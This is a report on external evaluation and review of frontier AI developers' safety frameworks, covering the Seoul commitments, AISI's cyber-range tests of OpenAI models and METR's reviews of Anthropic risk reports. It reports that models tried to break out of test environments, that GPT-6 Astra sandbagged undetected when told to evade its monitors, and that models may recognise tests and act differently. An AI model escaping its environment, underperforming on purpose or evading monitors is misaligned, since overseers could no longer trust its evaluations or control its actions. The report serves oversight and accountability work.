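# External Model Evaluation and External Review of Whether AI Developers Follow Their Safety Frameworks

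## What the Seoul commitments ask about outsiders

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish policies on how they will handle severe risks, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. Outsiders can check how a company handles those risks in several ways, two of which are easy to confuse. In an external model evaluation, outsiders test what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold up. In a compliance review, outsiders check whether the company did what its own policy says.

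Suppose a company is about to release a new model and invites a group of biologists to question it about growing and spreading a pathogen. They report that its answers would be of real help to a novice. This is an evaluation of the model. Suppose the company's policy also promised weapons tests before every release, and a filter on dangerous biology questions if the model did well on them. A reviewer checking whether the company followed its policy has to find out whether staff ran those tests, whether they ran them on the version that customers got, and whether the filter was working on launch day. Most of the evidence for this is in records and interviews, so the reviewer may never use the model. The results of the two checks can differ, since a company that keeps every promise may still release a dangerous model if the promises were weak, and a model may happen to be harmless even if the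 company skipped every test it promised.

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments mention both kinds of check, but the companies promised much less outside checking than a first reading suggests.

### Safety frameworks and their parts

The policy in the example is a safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, define one as a corporate policy that sets out how a company manages risk and justifies why this keeps the risk acceptable. Companies use different names for it: Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The clauses quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) give a good idea of what goes into them. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI models,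 and it introduced the concept in 2023.)

A safety framework is basically a set of if-then commitments, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes as nested. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the company applies safeguards it chose in advance. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

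Tests show whether a model has reached the threshold. A careless test can miss a dangerous ability, since a model that refuses weapons questions may still know the answers, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals. The same policy therefore required Anthropic to test models without the safety training that could hide an ability, and to allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would use. Anthropic also promised a full assessment once a model had become notably more capable, and six months' worth of accumulated improvements was one of the triggers.

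One of the two main kinds of safeguards protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who has them can run it without the company's controls. The other limits what users can get out of the model once it is on sale. Decision rules determine what the company may do based on these safeguards. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for a "Critical" model it also requires safeguards during development. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, must restrict deployment if it can't reach the necessary level of deployment safeguards, and pause further development if it can't reach the necessary level of security. Some frameworks also specify who decides; at Amazon, senior leaders review the safeguard tests before a go/no-go decision.

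Not every framework has all of these parts. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, all addressed deployment safeguards, but only nine defined capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven addressed drawing out a model's full abilities in testing. A compliance review can't find a company in breach of a commitment it never made. Vague commitments are also hard to review. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as large as pausing development, and concluded that outsiders often can't tell from such wording whether a company has kept its commitments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticizes thresholds as often impossible to audit or to compare between companies.

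### Who signed in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Of the sixteen original signatories listed in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The rest were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. All sixteen committed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai signed just before that deadline, according to a 7 February report by the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

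That made twenty companies, and by the end of 2025 twelve of them had published a framework. Of the other eight, the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six as having published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having failed to honour the commitment.

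The commitments are voluntary. They set no penalty for breaking them and give no body the job of judging whether a company has kept them. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the UK Government press release but said that "other regulatory measures" would have to accompany them. Binding rules have since followed in California and the European Union, but in the meantime judging compliance was left to whoever took an interest, and few people did. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, complained on the day of the announcement that people paid almost no attention to whether companies were following the policies they already had.

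### Where outsiders come into the text

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, contains all eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments. Paragraphs I to V set out the steps of a safety framework: assessing the risks, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards, deciding in advance what to do when a model reaches a threshold, and continuing to improve at all of these.

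Under paragraph I, companies' risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", with independent evaluators and home governments given as examples of possible evaluators. This commits a company only to considering outside results where it thinks that appropriate. The company doesn't have to commission external evaluations or give testers the access they need to produce useful results. Access was already a problem in 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, four major developers had agreed six months before the summit to open their models to the UK's AI Safety Institute before release, and Politico had reported in late April that three of them had yet to do so.

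The preamble uses firmer language. It commits the companies to current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming", which means deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails, and it does not qualify this with "as appropriate". Of the tasks an outsider might do, red-teaming is therefore the one the signatories can best be said to have promised.

Under paragraph VI the companies undertake to adhere to paragraphs I to V. This is a promise to act, and an unqualified one, but the means are all internal: governance frameworks that the company itself develops and keeps reviewing, clear roles, enough resources. No outsider appears. Strictly, what the companies promise to adhere to here is the Seoul text, and a company's own framework may fall short of it. A company could write a framework with no thresholds of any kind, follow it to the letter, and still not have done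 what it promised in paragraph II. (The three frameworks without capability thresholds in METR's comparison, those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, are not clear cases of this. The Seoul definitions let companies build thresholds out of other things, such as estimates of risk.)

Only paragraph VIII covers outsiders' role in checking whether companies follow their safety frameworks. Each company commits to "explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of its models, the adequacy of its safety framework, and its adherence to that framework. Because the commitment is only to explain, a company can keep it by openly saying that nobody outside checks its adherence, but would break it by using a reviewer without disclosing it. Stein-Perlman's *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* notes that explaining whether something is happening is different from doing it.

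Each of the three things also needs its own answer. A company that lists the groups that tested its model has said something about model risks, but it still has to explain who, if anyone, judged its framework and who checked that staff followed it. Signatories' answers have mostly been about testing, probably partly because the paragraph doesn't specify how detailed the explanation should be, or where and how often it should appear.

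Such a mild duty has some merit. Outside reviews of adherence barely existed in 2024. When Anthropic later promised, in version 2.2 of its RSP, to commission one roughly every year, it noted that "this has not been done before for RSPs". A strict requirement to commission reviews might well have deterred companies from signing, or led to some very superficial reviews. It is easier to get a company to admit in writing that no outsider checks its adherence, and the admission might shame it into doing more. But this depends on somebody reading the answers and asking about the gaps.

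The one time politicians invoked paragraph VIII in public, they asked about testing. In *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 63 parliamentarians from across the UK accused Google DeepMind of breaching the paragraph by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a safety evaluation report. They wanted the company to state, for every release, which government agencies and independent third parties were testing the model, and when. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), the company replied that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. Neither the letter's demands nor the reply, as Nolan reported it, mentioned whether anyone outside Google DeepMind had checked that the company was following its own framework.

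In paragraph VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly singled out this exception as a limit on the whole promise. Some exception is hard to avoid, since a full public account of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them. But each company decides for itself when the exception applies. It should still share what it withholds from the public with trusted actors such as its home government, again "as appropriate".

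The exception appears in paragraph VII but not in paragraph VIII. On a plain reading, a company therefore can't cite commercial secrecy to avoid saying whether outsiders check its adherence to its safety framework. But it could disclose that an outside review took place and keep the findings private, because findings about how it carried out its commitments would fall under paragraph VII.

Signatories may also change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs, provided they publish the change and their reasons. Frameworks change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and four of them date from between February and May 2026. Anyone checking whether a company followed its framework must first establish which version was in force at the time.

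### Four questions for an outsider

Paragraph VIII lists three things to assess, but "assessing the risks" covers two different jobs. Outsiders can test the model themselves, or they can judge whether the evidence supports the developer's own written argument about the risk, as METR did in October 2025 and March 2026 with Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

Judging whether a framework is adequate is a separate task. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The researchers needed only the published documents, which they accept may not reflect what a company does. A compliance review is meant to check whether the company's practice matches its documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety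 frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also separates this kind of review from a review of adequacy.

| Question | Name of the check | What the outsider mainly examines | Part of paragraph VIII |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | External model evaluation | The model and its safeguards | Risks of the models |
| Is the developer's risk argument sound? | Risk assessment review | The developer's written assessment and the evidence behind it | Risks of the models |
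| Did the developer follow its framework? | Compliance review | Records, interviews and systems, set against the framework's text | Adherence to the framework |
| Is the framework good enough? | Adequacy review | The framework, set against the risks it should control | Adequacy of the framework |

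## Testing the model

In an external model evaluation, outsiders observe how a model behaves, with or without its safeguards, when they give it tasks or try to make it misbehave. Their findings concern the model's capabilities, its tendencies (what it does when it has a choice), or its robustness against attempts to get past its refusals and filters.

OpenAI's in-house tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, include an example of each, and outsiders could run similar tests. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts had the model look for unknown security flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and that it found several and built working attacks from them. To learn about its tendencies, staff gave it extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether it would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol,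 tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. When staff tried to trick both models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra was therefore better at hacking than its predecessor, but also better behaved and harder to trick, so testing only one of these would have given a misleading picture.

### How an evaluation proceeds

The developer and the evaluator first agree on which version of the model the evaluator gets, for how long, with which safeguards switched on, and with what documents. Different tests need different access. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an evaluator who wants to repeat a developer's test may need a nearly identical model plus the original prompts and scoring rules. A version with little safety training may help in measuring underlying ability, whereas attacking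 the safeguards requires a version that has them in place. The Forum, an industry body made up of AI developers, wants evaluators to get only the information they need, under confidentiality agreements. This is reasonable for security, but in practice the developer has a large say in how much information is enough.

Next the evaluator chooses tasks to stand in for the harm that people worry about. A quiz about pathogens may mostly measure knowledge of ordinary microbiology, and a hacking puzzle may mostly measure skill at puzzles. The difficulty of a task also matters and is hard to judge in advance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges (17%) than on Easy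 ones (14%). That could be noise, but it suggests that the labels were a poor guide to how difficult the challenges were for the models.

The evaluator then has to draw out the model's full ability, a process known as elicitation. This means giving the model suitable tools, good instructions and enough time, and adjusting them when it gets stuck for a trivial reason. Elicitation is laborious, and an evaluator who does little of it will get a score that is too low without knowing by how much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models that anyone can download and warned that it may have slightly underestimated them because it had not tuned them for the tests, according to The Decoder.

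Evaluators also have to choose how to score results. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 small, self-contained challenges at least once, and that its average success rate on a set of longer attack scenarios was 59%. Counting a task as solved after one success makes sense if an attacker can easily keep trying. An average better shows how dependable the model is. Testers also make mistakes. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects the model's scores on a health benchmark, which OpenAI had run with the wrong configuration.

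An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement will usually have to show the developer a draft before publication. This does little harm if the developer may only correct errors and remove secrets. If the developer can also change the conclusions or block publication, readers may see mainly the favourable evaluations, so a good report states which rights the developer had. There is no common standard for this, and the Frontier Model Forum lists rules for sharing findings while protecting commercial secrets among the issues the industry still has to work out.

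Finally, the evaluator or the developer publishes the results. AISI and Irregular put out their own reports. Other findings appear in the developer's system card, the document it publishes alongside a model. OpenAI did this with tests by the firm Gray Swan of whether outsiders could hijack GPT-6 Astra with instructions hidden in the material it reads. Readers of a system card depend on the developer to have chosen and summarised the findings fairly.

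### What developers want from outside testers

The Forum's 2025 report describes how its member companies use outside assessors, and it distinguishes three purposes. It calls them confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, an outsider examines the developer's existing assessment. The outsider may rerun the developer's tests. This often reveals errors in the original setup, or scores that shift with small changes in wording. The outsider may instead consider whether the tests measure the right thing, without running the model. The outsider may also review the developer's whole argument, from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. Only rerunning the tests is model evaluation in the sense used here. Reviewing the whole argument is a risk assessment review, like those METR has done for Anthropic.

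The Forum considers evidence robust if the safety claim it supports still holds when someone tests it in a different way. Outside testers choose their own methods or attack the safeguards as a criminal might. Outside testing adds the most here, because a developer's blind spots are likely to carry over into any test it designs. Although its report is about third parties, the Forum also accepts company staff for some of this testing, provided they are independent enough of the teams whose work they test.

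Supplementation means outsiders provide the developer with expertise or extra labor. A biosecurity specialist, for example, might help design a test that the company then uses internally. The Forum acknowledges that this is less about evaluating claims, and a company that listed such help as an outside check would overstate how much checking had taken place.

None of the three purposes is to find out whether a developer kept the promises in its safety framework. Confirmation comes closest, because it can include checking whether the developer's evaluations "match internal requirements". A thorough check of this kind would cover compliance with the testing part of a framework, but not with its security measures or its rules for pausing development. The Forum also excludes broader AI auditing practices, evaluations of general performance, and assessments of compliance with regulation from its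 report. It says it is describing current practice, not setting standards, so the omission of framework compliance probably reflects what its members were asking outsiders to do in 2025.

### AISI's cyber test of the Astra models

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, an evaluation of three OpenAI models' ability to break into a computer network without human help. Zero Energy is the simulated network used in the test. AISI calls such networks cyber ranges, and experts build them so that a model has to carry out an entire attack.

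The Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one and followed many standard defensive practices. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had expected it to last, but two of the three models solved it the first time AISI used it.

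| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A technical fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs, which headlines tended to feature, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

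Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this network. If the model's true success rate on it were below about 78%, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than one time in twenty (0.78¹² is about 0.05). The result is weaker evidence about networks in general, because all twelve runs used the same one. Results also depend on how long the evaluator lets each run last. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes would have counted as failures. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

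OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition, and AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's rating.

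The rating looks well supported, though one could argue that the attack in AISI's test wasn't quite complete or that the target wasn't quite hardened. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began more or less as an attacker who already has a foothold, so the test didn't fully cover getting in from outside. No security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved none of its Elite challenges, which is another reason not to overstate the model's abilities. Still, a model has to meet only one of the conditions, and AISI's result agrees with those of OpenAI's own tests on a browser and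 an operating system.

### What follows from the rating

A "Critical" rating commits OpenAI to stronger safeguards during a model's development and before its release. OpenAI has given a fairly detailed account of what it did for GPT-6 Astra. It encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access to them. It monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, using a system that alerts staff who can stop the work. It required models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them, and paused any work that did not meet the new requirements. It held back one large training run until 28 August, when it says the new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September it announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release under the framework.

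AISI's test can't show whether OpenAI took any of these steps, because the models would have broken into Zero Energy just as easily if OpenAI had not encrypted or paused anything. To find out, somebody would have to check the access logs, the records of the training run, and the date each control came into force. If anything, the test result makes it more important to find out, since the strictest requirements apply only to a model that really is at the "Critical" level.

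AISI tested a then-unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, as Constantin reports. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and AISI's report came out two weeks later. By then GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for almost three months. For the public, AISI's report therefore corroborated a rating that OpenAI had already given and acted on. The scores don't show whether anyone at OpenAI took the November results into account before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra.

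### How far a test result reaches

AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can do so under those conditions, and it may be able to do more. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the ability or the evaluator may have failed to elicit it. Neither outcome provides evidence about abilities that weren't tested. Zero Energy had no defenders, so the runs don't show whether the Astra models could avoid detection or cause lasting damage in a live network. They also provide no evidence about biological weapons, for which OpenAI's framework has separate thresholds.

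A finding also applies only to the version that the evaluator tested. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an older AISI range in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model) completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also solved an industrial control range that no earlier model had solved. Both checkpoints had the same name, so a reader who knew only the first score would have badly underestimated the newer one.

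A model may recognise a test and act differently because of it. It might behave unusually well, or it might hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model managed to underperform without detection. This isn't evidence that the model does so without instruction, but it does make a low score less reassuring. High scores on capability tests don't have this problem, because a model can't fake a break-in that it is unable to carry out. Tests of tendencies are the most vulnerable. Astra never misbehaved in the test where GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved 56% of the time, which could reflect better values or could partly reflect a better ability to recognise tests. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model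 is reliable across settings.

AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. That was the right choice for measuring capability, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. But because the safeguards were off, the results do not measure what an ordinary customer could get out of GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. Evaluators could attack those safeguards in a separate test with all of them switched on. A good result would show that the safeguards held against those particular attacks on the version tested.

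## Reviewing a developer's own risk assessment

Deciding whether to release a model, or keep using it internally, takes more than test results. Someone, usually the developer, has to combine them with other evidence, such as how closely staff monitor the model, and argue from all of it to a conclusion about risk. In a risk assessment review, an outsider judges that argument, normally with access to some evidence the public can't see.

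Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of what a reviewer has to work through. It is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developer didn't intend) rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they keep hidden and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A reviewer can dispute a single claim, or accept them all and still doubt that together they support the conclusion. The seventh claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. No test of a model could establish that, so somebody has to think about what might be missing.

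### What Anthropic's policy requires

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's rules for external review of its Risk Reports. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest on 6 November, when Ajeya Cotra of METR discussed it (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic says it will work toward "comprehensive, public external review" of the reports, but it calls the practice an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. Anthropic must complete a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted".

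A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. This could happen because models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or because Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase. The doubling is relative to both the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research and the rate the company would otherwise expect.

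Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a 9-fold scale-up. At double the rate, a year would bring roughly an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, since twice the input needn't produce twice the progress.

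A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out so much important information that readers can't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Any of four parties can make that judgement: the CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version and could object if they thought the public version left out too much. In April, version 3.2 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) gave the LTBT the power to request a review even when neither condition applies, and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

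Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and they need some incentive to be candid. Neither they, their superiors nor their organisation can have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies.

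METR, which has done most of this work so far, meets the financial conditions fairly comfortably. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it depends on developers for access, which gives it some reason to soften its criticism if it wants to be invited back.

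Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the LTBT, and ask for public comments within 30 days. By then the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report and decided what to do about the models. A review on this timetable can therefore influence later decisions, but will usually come too late to affect the one the report was written to justify. Anthropic says it will try to move toward having reviews finished before the board and the LTBT look at the report.

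The review has to cover whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. They also comment on the redactions, including whether the stated reasons are convincing and whether anything redacted matters to their disagreements with the company. That last comment is especially useful to the public because it shows when a disagreement depends on information outsiders can't see. Reviewers have to protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

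### From the pilot to a critical verdict

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described as practice for obligations that the policy might later impose. They argued that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

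For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the report with and without redactions and let METR ask staff questions. Anthropic (2025) had removed some passages that might help people misuse models, and others that were commercially sensitive and had too little public benefit to justify publishing. It asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account from Anthropic's side, METR disagreed on some details but agreed that the risk was very low. METR also warned that its methods would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review. This is a serious limitation, because a reviewer who relies on the developer's documents and answers can find gaps in an argument much more easily than false statements.

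The next review concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The policy in force at the time required the company to make a written case about misalignment if a model crossed a threshold for AI research ability. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. So it wrote a sabotage risk report, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

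*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covers two versions of Anthropic's report, dated 11 February and 3 March. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and some other materials. METR found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places, and agreed that the risk was low. Its main worries were that the model might have recognised some of the tests, which would weaken the evidence about the model's alignment, and that some misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed.

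METR reached a much less favourable verdict in May 2026, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger that AI might automate AI research and drastically speed it up. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used models, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic's overall argument left out one way in which AI research could speed up substantially.

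The section contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it summarised a lot of evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate.

A reviewer can find an argument inadequate without finding that the risk is high. METR could have believed, without contradiction, that the risk was low and that Anthropic had failed to show it. Finding the argument inadequate is still valuable, because running the model again would not have revealed that a staff survey was too small.

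Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. This is a good objection to treating any of these reviews as a certificate of safety. For example, nobody has established how large a staff survey must be to justify calling a risk "low". But the May review suggests that reviewers can do useful work without an agreed standard, because they can still notice when a conclusion rests on very little evidence.

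### The August 2026 report

In its August report, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research "low", though with less confidence. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes, with some disapproval, that the LTBT had not requested an external review at the time. METR nevertheless reviewed two sections of the report, on very different terms.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a veto would be hard to reconcile with section 3.6, which lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. If the review had been mandatory, Anthropic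 would have had to give up that right.

Five days before this review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

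METR examined the other section, on automated research, in much more depth. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR data on computing power, training and the test scores of unreleased models, as well as its forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR published two documents about this work on 5 November.

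One review examined Anthropic's argument. In its public August report, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was some way short of the threshold.

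METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July, the date the report covers, were low. METR also thought it plausible that these models had crossed the "early warning threshold" by then.

The other document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was METR's own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. METR compared progress since October 2025 with the earlier trend, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

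| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though with substantial uncertainty.

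### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely publish its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra says the redacted material included METR's reasons for thinking that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, and Mowshowitz says it included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

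The published figures are compatible with both almost no acceleration (1.1) and nearly a tripling (2.9), and many of the reasons for settling on about two are secret. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to make. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

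Anthropic's reason for the redactions is sensible. A detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help competitors speed up theirs, which could make the risk worse. So the best evidence of whether a company has crossed this threshold will often be the evidence it has most reason to hide. Outside review is most useful in such cases, but the public can't check the reviewer's work.

### Whether review is now mandatory

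Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed its acceleration threshold. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

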